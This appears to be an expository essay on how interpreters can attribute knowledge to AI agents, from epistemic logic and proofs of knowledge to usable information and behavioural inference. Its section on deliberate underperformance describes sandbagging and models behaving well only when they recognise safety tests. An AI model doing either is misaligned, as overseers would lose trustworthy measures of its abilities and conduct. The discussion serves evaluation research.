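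The father's announcement told Alice and Bob something they could already see. But before he spoke, Alice didn't know that *Bob* knew it, because she might have been clean, and then Bob would have seen no mud. Without the announcement, they would have kept answering no forever. An interpreter who listed only what each child knew about the mud could not explain why the announcement made a difference.

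A group can also know something that none of its members knows. Halpern and Moses say that a group has *distributed knowledge* of φ if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know φ. Suppose an agent has an unexplained note to avoid North Bridge, and an operator hasn't read the note but knows that only a closure leads to such a note. The agent and the operator then have distributed knowledge of the closure.

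### Unlimited inference

If φ is true at every point that looks the same to the agent, so is everything that follows from φ. On the view-based definition, as on Newell's, the agent therefore knows all the consequences of what it knows, including every theorem of mathematics. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. For example, an agent with a map and a list of 60 deliveries counts as knowing the shortest route between them, although finding it could take a lot of computation. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that their definition ascribes knowledge to processors that need not be aware of it or do any computation to get it.

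The definition also makes the agent implausibly good at knowing its own limits. If it doesn't know φ, it knows that it doesn't, because what it knows depends only on its view, which is the same at every point in question. An agent with only a toll rule would therefore know that it doesn't know whether North Bridge is closed. But such an agent may well tell a dispatcher, with no sign of doubt, that the bridge is closed.

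Theorists accept this as an idealisation. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, argues that without simplifying assumptions, the noise of real cases would hide the deep structure of knowledge. The agents in the paper are like systems shut in an empty room with nothing to do but list theorems all day. This is reasonable for studying the logic of knowledge, but it makes the definition much better at ruling knowledge out than at establishing it. If an agent's view would be the same whether or not the city had closed the bridge, the agent cannot know about the closure, however intelligent it is. But even when its view does settle whether the bridge is closed, the agent may never have worked out the answer.

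One reply is to count only what the processor can work out. Halpern and Moses agree that if a processor's knowledge is supposed to match what it can do, the definition often has to depend on its computing power. Their more general definition allows this. It assigns to each processor a set of facts that it believes, which can be any set that depends only on the processor's history, and the beliefs count as knowledge if they are true at every point in the system. A modeller could include only what a particular program can derive from the agent's memory in one second. The agent could then know *p*, and know that *p* implies *q*, without knowing *q*. However, the modeller has to choose the program and the time limit, and the answer depends on that choice.

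### Proofs of knowledge

Cryptographers can't ignore computing power, because most of their secrets follow logically from public information. Anyone who sees a public key has, in principle, enough information to work out the matching private key, so on the view-based definition they already know it. Cryptography relies on the fact that calculating the private key would take far too long.

People often need to show that they know a secret without revealing it, for example when they log in to a remote computer. The party with the secret is called the prover, and the party checking is the verifier. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) builds on an idea of Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff to define what it means for the prover to know the secret. Roughly, the prover knows it if an efficient program, called a knowledge extractor, could compute it by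 using the prover. The extractor can run the prover repeatedly, choose what messages to send it and read the replies.

One example is a protocol that Claus Schnorr published in 1989. All its arithmetic uses remainders. A version with small numbers uses powers of 2 and their remainders on division by 23. These remainders repeat every 11 steps, because 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1, so we can replace any exponent with its remainder on division by 11. The prover's secret is 7, and the public value is 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128.

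1. The prover picks a random number, here 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16. This is the commitment.
2. The verifier sends back a random challenge from 0 to 10, here 3.
3. The prover multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds the random number. This gives 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which leaves 3 on division by 11, so the answer is 3.
4. The verifier checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³. Both leave 8 on division by 23, so the verifier accepts.

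The random number hides the secret, since the verifier sees only the sum. But an extractor can save the prover's state just after it sends 16. It sends the challenge 3 and gets the answer 3. Then it *rewinds* the prover to the saved state and sends the challenge 5. The prover is still using the same random number, so it answers 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which leaves 6. If *k* is the random number and *s* is the secret, the extractor now has two equations, with remainders on division by 11:

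*k* + 3*s* = 3
*k* + 5*s* = 6

Subtracting one from the other gives *s* = (3 − 6)/(3 − 5) = 3/2. Here 3/2 means the number that gives 3 when doubled, which is 7, because 2 × 7 = 14 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11.

This doesn't work without rewinding. An ordinary verifier can run the protocol twice, but the prover picks a new random number each time, which leaves two equations with three unknowns. A record of one successful conversation isn't evidence of knowledge either. Suppose a cheat who doesn't know the secret guesses that the challenge will be 3. The cheat decides to answer 3 and works backwards to a commitment that will pass the check, which is 8 divided by 12, or 16. If the guess is right, the conversation consists of the numbers 16, 3 and 3, exactly as it did with the honest prover, but the cheat could not have answered a challenge of 5. Bellare and Goldreich point out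 more generally that if a proof of knowledge reveals nothing else (a "zero-knowledge" proof), a single accepted conversation can't be enough for the extractor.

A cheat who guesses has a 1 in 11 chance of success. Bellare and Goldreich call this kind of probability the *knowledge error*, κ. If *p* is the probability that a prover convinces the verifier, their definition requires that whenever *p* is greater than κ, the extractor finds the secret in an average of at most

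|*x*|ᶜ / (*p* − κ) steps,

where |*x*| is the length of the public input and *c* is a constant. In the example, the limit for a prover that succeeds 2 times in 11 is ten times as long as for one that always succeeds. The definition requires nothing for a prover that does no better than guessing. Repeating the protocol three times, with a new challenge each time, reduces the knowledge error to about 1 in 1,331.

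The extractor gets the public information and can use the prover, but it doesn't get the prover's private inputs or random choices. Bellare and Goldreich wanted to capture the knowledge that an interaction demonstrates, which may be less than the prover knows. A machine that stored the number 7 but refused to answer challenges would not have demonstrated that it knew the secret, and concluding that it didn't know the secret would be under-attribution.

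On Bellare and Goldreich's definition, a prover with unlimited computing power can know things that no ordinary computer could ever work out. They strongly disagreed with some earlier authors, who had claimed that it makes no sense to speak of such a machine's knowledge. Their definition counts each use of the prover as one step for the extractor, however long the prover takes to reply. In *More on Proofs of Knowledge*, Halevi and Micali (1998) proposed a stricter definition, which guarantees that a prover takes a comparable amount of time to give a proof as it does when someone extracts the knowledge.

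This works well for secrets that are hard to find but easy to check. (The secret in the example is easy to find, since anyone could try all 11 possibilities, but real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.) It works less well for the bridge. The question of whether North Bridge is closed has only two possible answers. If the interpreter can check them by going to look, they don't need the agent. If they can't, extracting the word "closed" doesn't help, because they would get the same word from an agent with only a toll rule.

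Rewinding is still useful to an operator who can copy an agent's whole state, because the operator can restart the agent from the same point with different inputs and see how its answers change. A customer who talks to the same agent through a chat window usually can't do that, and so may be unable to find out something about the agent that the operator can. But this does not make the agent's knowledge relative to either of them, because the cryptographic definition requires only that an extractor *exists*, whether or not any particular interpreter can run it.

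### Why resemblance and correlation are not enough

An extractor has to interact with the machine, but Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, wanted to detect knowledge without interacting with it. Flint's example was a robot vacuum cleaner that unexpectedly learns a lot about human psychology. Its owner might want to switch it off, but if it can deceive people, there is no point in asking it what it knows. Flint therefore looked for a definition in terms of physics alone, which would cover even knowledge accumulating in one corner of a sealed shipping container full of animals, plants and computers. Flint tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

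The simplest answer, that the corner comes to resemble the rest of the container, doesn't cover every case. A paper chart resembles the coast because its markings have the same layout as the headlands and bays, but the same chart could be stored as a computer file, and the memory cells would look nothing like a coast.

Mutual information avoids this problem because it does not depend on what anything looks like. It measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

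*I*(X; Y) = *H*(Y) − *H*(Y | X),

where *H*(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and *H*(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know X. If examining the computer file saves someone 1,000 yes-or-no questions about the coast, it has 1,000 bits of mutual information with it. Unfortunately, so might a rock. Light bounces off the Earth and strikes a rock in orbit, and each photon may leave a minute trace on its surface. A vast amount of information about human affairs builds up there, but the rock doesn't know anything.

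One commenter on the post accepted that the rock does have this knowledge, at least when considered in full subatomic detail. Flint replied that the point was to find out what an AI system could act on. A vacuum cleaner with hours of video of its owners is less worrying than one with a working model of their psychology, even if somebody could in principle build the model from the video. The commenter's definition seems of little use to the owners, since it would attribute detailed knowledge of human psychology to almost everything in the house.

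The third answer was to ignore subatomic traces and count only information in stable digital states, such as the zeros and ones in a computer. That rules out the rock, but it implies that a camera that records everything has more knowledge than a person who understood what they saw but has forgotten most of it.

Flint's last attempt was to define knowledge by its effect on action. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* describes a self-driving go-kart that builds up a picture of the next bend as it approaches. If someone could swap a right-hand bend for a left-hand one at the last moment, the go-kart would handle it worse than if the bend had always gone left, because the knowledge it had gathered would mislead it. A cruder go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course would do equally badly either way, even if it carried a recorder that stored data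 from dozens of sensors. So this definition correctly excludes the recorder's data, which the go-kart never uses.

The counterexample to this definition is a ship whose crew draws an accurate chart of a coast. The ship sinks before anyone uses the chart, so the chart never affects what anyone does. Flint thought it would be strange to deny that knowledge was accumulating on board. A commenter pointed out that the same argument applies to the go-kart's recorder, since someone could take it out and study the data. On this view, the chart and the recorder differ in how much computation it would take to use them. A navigator can steer by the chart straight away, but someone using the recorder would first have to work out the shape of the track from its raw data.

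Another comment on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* proposed defining knowledge relative to an agent. On this definition, the chart holds knowledge for a navigator to the extent that they can adjust their steering to the coast by looking at the chart instead of the coast. Ten thousand hours of video taken from ships would also hold some knowledge, but less, because the navigator would have to spend a long time watching it first. This seems the most promising of the proposals, although its author had not worked out what to say about a navigator whose goals have nothing to do with that coast.

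### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues had already expressed this idea mathematically in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Their first example is an enemy's encrypted messages, which may contain complete information about the enemy's plans but are useless without the key to anyone with realistic computing power. Ordinary mutual information doesn't reflect this, since it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

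Their measure limits the observer to a set of predictors, V. A predictor takes in X and gives a probability for each possible value of Y. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same thing for predictors that don't see X. The usable information about Y in X is the difference:

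I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

For example, suppose an agent stores two bits for each bridge, and a bridge is closed exactly when its two bits differ. All four combinations are equally common, so half the bridges are closed. Without the bits, a predictor can do no better than give each answer a probability of ½, so H_V(Y | ∅) is one bit. A predictor that uses only one of the bits still can't do better than ½, so its usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A predictor that compares both bits from the same memory is always right, so its usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

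Suppose the agent compares the bits itself and writes the result in a third place. A predictor that reads only the new bit gets one bit of usable information. Processing data can therefore add usable information, although in ordinary information theory it can never add information about anything else. Xu and colleagues treat this as an advantage of their measure. It also avoids the most serious part of the problem of logical omniscience, because an agent can gain usable information by working out a consequence of what it has stored, even without new evidence.

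Usable information can also differ by direction. In Schnorr's protocol, with realistically large numbers, computing the public value from the secret is easy, but the reverse is very hard. If V contains only predictors that run in a reasonable time, the secret provides a lot of usable information about the public value, which provides hardly any about the secret.

This measure also solves the problem of the rock, because no predictor we could actually build would learn much about human affairs from the state of the rock's surface, while a child could learn a good deal from a newspaper. In the discussion of Flint's post, one commenter suggested that whether an object contains knowledge depends on who is interpreting it. Flint asked whether there was no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe and designed for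 any intelligent species to decode. On this measure there is a large difference for every realistic observer, and it would disappear only for an observer with unlimited computation.

Suppose half of all bridges are closed, and a note about a bridge is right 90% of the time. The best predictor gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever the note says, so the note has about 0.53 bits of usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of this measure for single cases. If the note is right about North Bridge, the observer gains log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If the note is wrong, the value is log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.3 bits, which is negative because the observer would have predicted better without the note.

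Another practical advantage is that researchers can estimate usable information from examples. Xu and colleagues proved bounds on the likely error of such estimates, which typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. One of the predictors in V may fit the examples by chance if V has too many complicated ones, and an observer with only very simple predictors may miss a real connection. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a great deal of information but little that is usable if it stores that information in a highly nonlinear form. The two bits are a small example, since no weighted sum of them helps predict closures. Probes, the small decoders researchers use to read a model's activations, are often limited to weighted sums.

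*Mecha-nudges for Machines* calls usable information "observer-relative", but the relativity is fairly mild. Once people agree on V and the range of cases, the amount of usable information is a fact that any of them could get wrong. They can reasonably disagree about which V to use, but for attributing knowledge it should be the set of predictors that the agent itself can apply to its memory. An engineer whose decoder compares the two bits will credit the agent with knowledge it can't use if the agent's route planner reads only the first. If the planner does compare the bits but the engineer tries only weighted sums, the engineer will conclude that the agent knows nothing about closures, even though it steers every van round them.

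Usable information is not enough for knowledge, even with the right V. Suppose the city closes its toll bridges for repair more often than its other bridges. A list of tolls then contains some usable information about closures, which an agent's planner could extract. But an agent that uses the list only to save money has no belief about whether North Bridge is closed, and would send a van over it if the city abolished its toll.

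## Inferring knowledge from behaviour

An interpreter who can see only what a system does has to infer its beliefs from its actions. The interpreter assumes that the system has certain goals and pursues them fairly sensibly, as in Newell's principle of rationality, and then looks for beliefs that would make its actions a sensible way to reach those goals. But in the bridge case, more than one combination of goals and beliefs explains the same detour.

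### The trade-off between beliefs and desires

Suppose the detour round North Bridge adds 15 minutes. A van that drives to the bridge and finds it closed loses 45 minutes, and it has to pay a £6 toll on the approach road either way. Let *q* be the probability the agent gives to the bridge being closed, and let *w* be the number of minutes it would spend to save £1. An agent that minimises its expected losses takes the detour if

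45*q* + 6*w* > 15.

An agent that is certain the bridge is closed and doesn't care about money (*q* = 1, *w* = 0) takes the detour, because 45 is more than 15. An agent that is certain the bridge is open and would spend three minutes to save a pound (*q* = 0, *w* = 3) also takes it, because 18 is more than 15. Many combinations in between give the same result. A dispatcher who sees the detour therefore learns only that *q* and *w* are not both small.

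The dispatcher can learn more by seeing what the agent does when the situation changes. Suppose the city suspends the toll, the agent hears about it, and roadworks make the detour longer on some days than on others. If the agent now only accepts detours of up to 9 minutes, then 45*q* = 9, so *q* = 0.2. If it accepts detours of up to 21 minutes once the toll is back, then 9 + 6*w* = 21, so *w* = 2. The agent had thought all along that the bridge was probably open, and it took the 15-minute detour mainly because of the toll.

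Those answers depend on the formula, which assumes that the agent adds up time and money in this way, knows how much of each every route takes, and always picks the route with the lower total.

### When nobody knows how rational the agent is

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an interpreter who knows what an agent would do in every situation but not how rational it is. They divided the explanation of its behaviour into a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy, meaning a complete set of choices. A pair fits the agent if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the agent's actual policy. Some planner fits any reward function, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. For example, if an agent gets every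 van in on time, its behaviour is consistent with wanting the vans to be late and planning very badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help an interpreter rule out far-fetched pairs. They measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the agent's policy, π. The pair with a planner that ignores its reward contains hardly anything else, so it is about as simple as a pair can be. So is a pair that rewards the agent for doing exactly what it does. A realistic pair also has to specify the agent's biases, which takes more code. Even if somebody wrote one down, reversing its reward and planner together would add very little code and attribute to the agent the opposite of what it really wants.

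This argument is about goals and planning, and Armstrong and Mindermann were thinking mainly of machines that try to work out what humans want. It also bears on beliefs, because the planner includes everything that comes between the reward and the behaviour, and they count false beliefs among the ways people can be irrational. If the interpreter can't determine the agent's goal, the agent's belief is also uncertain. An agent that believes North Bridge is open would still have a reason to take the detour if it wanted its vans to be late.

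Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that interpreters need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't come from observation alone. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. The assumptions are easy to defend for an agent that a company built to deliver parcels, but harder to defend for a general-purpose system that may have picked up unintended goals in training. The argument is also limited to inference from behaviour alone. Two agents with the same policy can compute it differently, and someone who can inspect the computation may be able to tell them apart.

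### What a capable agent must have learned

Some researchers start from an agent's success instead of its rationality. If an agent copes with enough different demands, perhaps it could do so only by learning how its surroundings work. The "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, is much weaker than the claim people often quote it for, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Even a regulator that does the same thing in every situation can count as a "model" in the theorem's sense.

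*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves something much closer to the popular version. It shows that an agent that makes good decisions after a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, at least of the parts that affect how well its decisions turn out. A causal model describes what would happen if someone intervened, which correlations alone can't show. For example, if the river is high on the days when North Bridge is closed, high water may be closing the bridge, or storms may be causing both.

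Their proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must choose between North Bridge and the ring road without knowing whether the bridge is open. The ring road always takes 20 minutes. The bridge takes 10 minutes if it is open and 40 if it is closed, so the agent should switch to the ring road when the probability of a closure passes 1/3. An observer tells the agent that engineers will force the river high with probability *m*, and will otherwise hold the bridge open. If the agent switches at *m* = 2/3, it is choosing as if a high river closes the bridge half the time, because 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. If the agent had learned that storms were the real cause of closures, it would expect forcing the river high to have no effect on them, and would switch at some other value of *m* or not at all.

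The agent doesn't have to be perfect. When its decisions are only slightly worse than the best possible ones, the error in the recovered model grows roughly in proportion to the shortfall, though the observer may miss weak causal links. The other assumptions are more demanding:

- The observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve.
- The agent knows what has changed, and copes with changes to every relevant part of the environment, in any mixture.
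- The agent's decisions do not themselves affect the environment, as they would if its vans caused traffic jams.

The theorem also fails in a few finely balanced environments. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to hold without the third assumption, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending it to decisions that do affect the environment.

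Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a companion theorem about agents that can pursue many goals in a single environment. The observer gives the agent a series of either-or goals that differ only in a number, *k*. For example, the agent must either leave by the east gate and then be on time in at most *k* of its next ten crossings of South Bridge, or leave by the west gate and be on time in more than *k*. The agent can't influence whether a crossing is on time, so its choice of gate shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If the real probability of being on time is 0.7, the best possible agent leaves by the west gate when *k* is 6 or less and by the east gate when *k* is 7 or more. From that switch, the observer can estimate the probability at about 0.7.

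Let *P* be the real probability that an action in a given situation has a given result, and let *P̂* be the observer's estimate. If the agent can handle goals with up to *n* successive parts, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below that of the best possible agent, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With *P* = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.063 for an agent that can handle 51-part goals, and about 0.032 for one that can handle 201 parts. The guarantee is much less useful for rare events, because an error of 0.03 is 30 times the real probability if that probability is 0.001. An agent can therefore do well by this standard without having learned anything about events as rare as some bridge closures.

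This approach avoids the trade-off between beliefs and desires because the observer sets the goal and the agent demonstrably achieves it. It doesn't work for agents that pursue only immediate results. Their choices can show that one crossing is better than another, but they put no useful limit on how likely either is to succeed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. It also shows that a much smaller set of goals, each offering only two alternatives, is enough.

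Real agents are rarely competent at everything, so Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents that did not meet its assumptions. They trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee useless, but the models the researchers recovered were still accurate on average, and more so for agents that could handle longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) similarly treats it as unrealistic to expect a general agent to know its whole environment. It proposes certifying an agent's model only in the areas where the agent performs well, because one badly learned step can ruin a guarantee that covers the whole environment.

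Richens and colleagues declined to draw "deeper epistemological claims about what the agent knows" from these theorems. They showed that an observer can calculate a model from the agent's choices, but the agent may never use such a model to plan. Their method also recovers how the environment really works, which may differ from how the agent thinks it works. To recover the agent's own view, the observer has to assume that the agent's choices are nearly the best ones given that view. The method can also attribute too little knowledge, because an agent that has an excellent model but plans poorly fails too many tasks for the theorems to apply.

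The bridge case falls outside the 2025 theorem for a more basic reason. The theorem requires the probabilities to stay the same and the agent to see the full state of its environment. If Monday's closure changes the probabilities, the theorem doesn't apply. If the closure is part of the state, the theorem assumes the agent can see it. Either way, the theorem could show that the agent had learned how often crossings are slow, but not that it had found out the bridge closed on Monday.

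### Beliefs that behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked what an observer can infer about an agent's decisions in situations where nobody has watched it. They began by generously assuming that the agent has a causal model, chooses whatever it expects to work best, and is right about the effects of its decisions in the situations the observer has seen. They also assumed that the observer knows the agent's goals.

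Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. It has learned exactly how patients do on each treatment, and how this varies with their blood pressure. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Only 40% of the patients in the data had that level naturally, and the data don't show how the others would do at it. Bellot and colleagues constructed two causal models that fit the data perfectly:

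| | Do well on A | Do well on B | The AI would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the data | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, on the first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, on the second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer can't tell which model the AI has, but the AI's past behaviour rules out some extreme possibilities. With the second drug, the advantage of B over A under the AI's model must lie between −40 and +80 percentage points, whereas without any data it could lie anywhere from −100 to +100. This narrower range still doesn't rule out either choice.

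Bellot and colleagues worked out exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. This is more likely if the new circumstances were already common in the data, and observations from additional environments narrow the range of possible decisions further. If the agent knows that something has changed but the observer has no idea how, the observer can't rule out any decision. The dispatcher would therefore learn more from one day without the toll than from another month of the same detours, since both explanations predict the same thing while the toll is in place.

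An observer can't infer some of an AI's beliefs from its behaviour, however long they watch. Under the definition of fairness Bellot and colleagues used, an AI regards a decision as fair to someone if it believes that person would have fared equally well as a member of a different group. Any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing that its decisions are perfectly fair or that they are far from fair. Nobody ever observes how the same person would have fared in another group, so an AI could be right about everything observable and still hold either belief. Behaviour reveals somewhat more about an AI's beliefs about harm, which an observer can narrow to a range.

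If the observer has no idea what the agent's goals are, nothing follows about what it will do in new circumstances, which is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. But even a rough idea helps a lot. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, and the observer knows only that this notion counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who do well. B's advantage could then be anywhere from −64 to +82 points, compared with the earlier range of −40 to +80. Interpreters of real systems usually have a rough idea of this kind, because they know what the developers rewarded, if not exactly what goals the system learned.

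### Acting as though something were true

An interpreter may not need a complete model of the agent's beliefs. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, proposed a test for one proposition at a time. An agent accepts a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would act differently if it observed that it was false. Let *D* be what the agent does, and let *D*(true) and *D*(false) be what it would do after each observation. It accepts the proposition if

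*D* = *D*(true) and *D*(true) ≠ *D*(false).

For the proposition that North Bridge is closed, five possible agents give these results:

| Agent | What it does | If it observed "closed" | If it observed "open" | Accepts that the bridge is closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the city's notice, has no toll rule | detour | detour | bridge | yes |
| Has only a toll rule | detour | detour | detour | no answer |
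| Read the notice and has a toll rule | detour | detour | detour | no answer |
| Heard nothing, has no toll rule | bridge | detour | bridge | no, it accepts that the bridge is open |
| Heard a rumour, has no toll rule | phones the city | detour | bridge | no, it accepts neither |

The test gives no answer when the agent would do the same thing whether the proposition was true or false. This keeps the dispatcher from over-attributing knowledge to the agent in the second row. But the agent in the third row has read the notice, so a dispatcher who took "no answer" to mean ignorance would under-attribute knowledge to it. If the toll were suspended, only the agent that had read the notice would keep to the detour, so the dispatcher could tell the two apart. For other propositions, there may be no such experiment. For example, the year the city built the bridge doesn't affect any route, so the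 agent's deliveries can't show whether it knows the date.

Accepting a proposition is also weaker than believing it. Without the toll, the agent in the first example takes a 15-minute detour whenever it thinks the probability of a closure is above 1/3. An agent that puts the probability at 0.4 would pass the test for accepting that the bridge is closed, even though it thinks the bridge is more likely to be open. People also treat a gun as loaded without believing that it is. An interpreter who wants to attribute belief should repeat the test with different stakes, to see whether the agent still acts as though the bridge is closed when that means a longer detour.

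The test also requires an observation that convinces the agent. If the dispatcher writes "North Bridge is open" in the agent's context and the agent keeps to the detour, it may be following a toll rule, or it may not believe the message.

### Good performance without a coherent model

Interpreters often infer from a long run of correct actions that a system understands its subject. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of how this inference can fail. In a simplified version of the game Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if the column has space. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

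In their main experiment, they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next turn in written directions between Manhattan intersections. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random ones. Both chose a legal next turn almost every time, and the first found the shortest route between new pairs of places in 97% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models had anything like a coherent map. If two routes lead to the same intersection, a model should allow the same onward routes to a given destination after either one. If they lead to different intersections, it should identify onward routes that are possible from one but not the other. A perfect map would score 1 on both tests. Finally, the researchers replaced some of the models' turns with random legal ones, much as road closures force a driver to change route.

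| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the same place alike | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Tells different places apart | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 50% of turns replaced | 0% | 97% |

The model that had learned from shortest routes looked like an expert until something pushed it off its usual path. Saying that it knew the street map would attribute too much to it. The other model is harder to judge. When the researchers drew the map its directions implied, some streets ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Correct directions with random mistakes added at the same rate produced a much better map, so occasional slips alone didn't explain the problem. Yet this model could still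 get across Manhattan when something else chose half its turns. It clearly knew how to find a way through the city, even if it didn't have consistent beliefs about where the streets are.

The same researchers found a similar gap in language models of the time. GPT-4 solved all of their seating puzzles when the clues fixed where all three people sat. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets alike.

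In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how a model learns new tasks. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving round their suns, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's laws should learn this task easily, since the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them, but the transformer's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula to describe those predictions, they got a different nonsensical one for each sample of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

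In the board game Othello, the researchers found a clue to what such models learn instead. They took models that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The models often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on these incorrect boards were frequently the same as on the real ones. The models had apparently learned enough about the board to tell which moves were legal. An interpreter could therefore credit them with knowing that a move is legal, but not always with knowing where the pieces are.

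The planetary result counts against inferring knowledge of a *law* from accurate predictions of one kind. It does not show that the transformer knew nothing about orbits. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them, and he clearly knew a good deal of astronomy. A model might also have useful information about forces that a small amount of extra training fails to bring out, in which case anyone relying on the test would attribute too little knowledge to it.

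These findings are consistent with the theorems about capable agents. The theorems apply to agents that succeed across a wide range of goals or changes, and the model trained on shortest routes failed as soon as the researchers tested it more widely. Anyone inferring knowledge from a system's success should therefore give more weight to how varied its successes are than to how often it succeeds.

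### Deliberate underperformance and test recognition

A low score is evidence of ignorance only if the system was trying to do well. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". A system might do it if, for example, it expected its developers to restrict it after a high score. The trade-off between beliefs and desires applies here too, because a system may answer wrongly either because it doesn't know the answer or because it wants to get it wrong. An interpreter who considers only the first explanation will attribute too little knowledge to the system, and may miss that it knows something dangerous.

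A system's failures are sometimes informative. Someone who guesses the answers to 100 true-or-false questions will get about 50 right, and the chance of getting 20 or fewer is less than one in a billion. A system that scores 20 must therefore have some information about which answers are right. It could be avoiding them on purpose, or it could have a mistaken theory that reliably points the wrong way. A score near 50 could reflect either ignorance or concealment. We can't rely on training to remove this ambiguity, because Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent.

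A system can also mislead an interpreter by behaving differently when it recognises a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution while the test lasted. The inspectors accurately measured how the cars ran, but only during tests. AI developers face a similar difficulty, because a model that behaves well in a safety test may have worked out what the test is for.

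Suppose that in 95% of its safety tests, a model considers that it might be in a test. This would be a reason to be cautious about using its good behaviour in those tests to predict how it would behave elsewhere. But a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, let alone knowing it.

Whether the model can *recognise* tests also depends on how often it has the same thought during ordinary work. If it had the thought in 90% of ordinary cases, the thought would hardly distinguish tests from ordinary work. If it had the thought in 5% of them, the thought would be 19 times as common in tests, and the model would be fairly good at telling the two apart.

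Ward and colleagues' test can also help here. A system accepts that it is in a test if it behaves as it would after learning that it was in one, and would behave differently after learning that it wasn't. If it would behave the same way in both cases, its behaviour can't show whether it has recognised the test, and the interpreter would have to look for signs of recognition in its activations.

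## Reading part of an agent's memory

An interpreter who can read an agent's memory has evidence that behaviour alone can't provide. The dispatcher could search the delivery agent's notes for the city's notice, and an engineer could examine the model's activations while it plans a route. But finding "North Bridge is closed" in the agent's memory doesn't show that the agent believes it, so the interpreter still has to find out whether the agent takes the sentence to be true and whether it ever uses it.

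### Notes as beliefs

Some agents keep a "memory stream", a running file of what they have observed, concluded and planned. According to *AI Wellbeing*, the best candidates for such an agent's beliefs are sentences in this file. The main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. A program recorded each agent's observations in plain English and used a language model to score their importance. To plan an agent's day, the program gave the model the memories that mattered most. On this proposal, a sentence is a belief because of how the agent uses it, so the same sentence in a file that the program never opened wouldn't be a belief.

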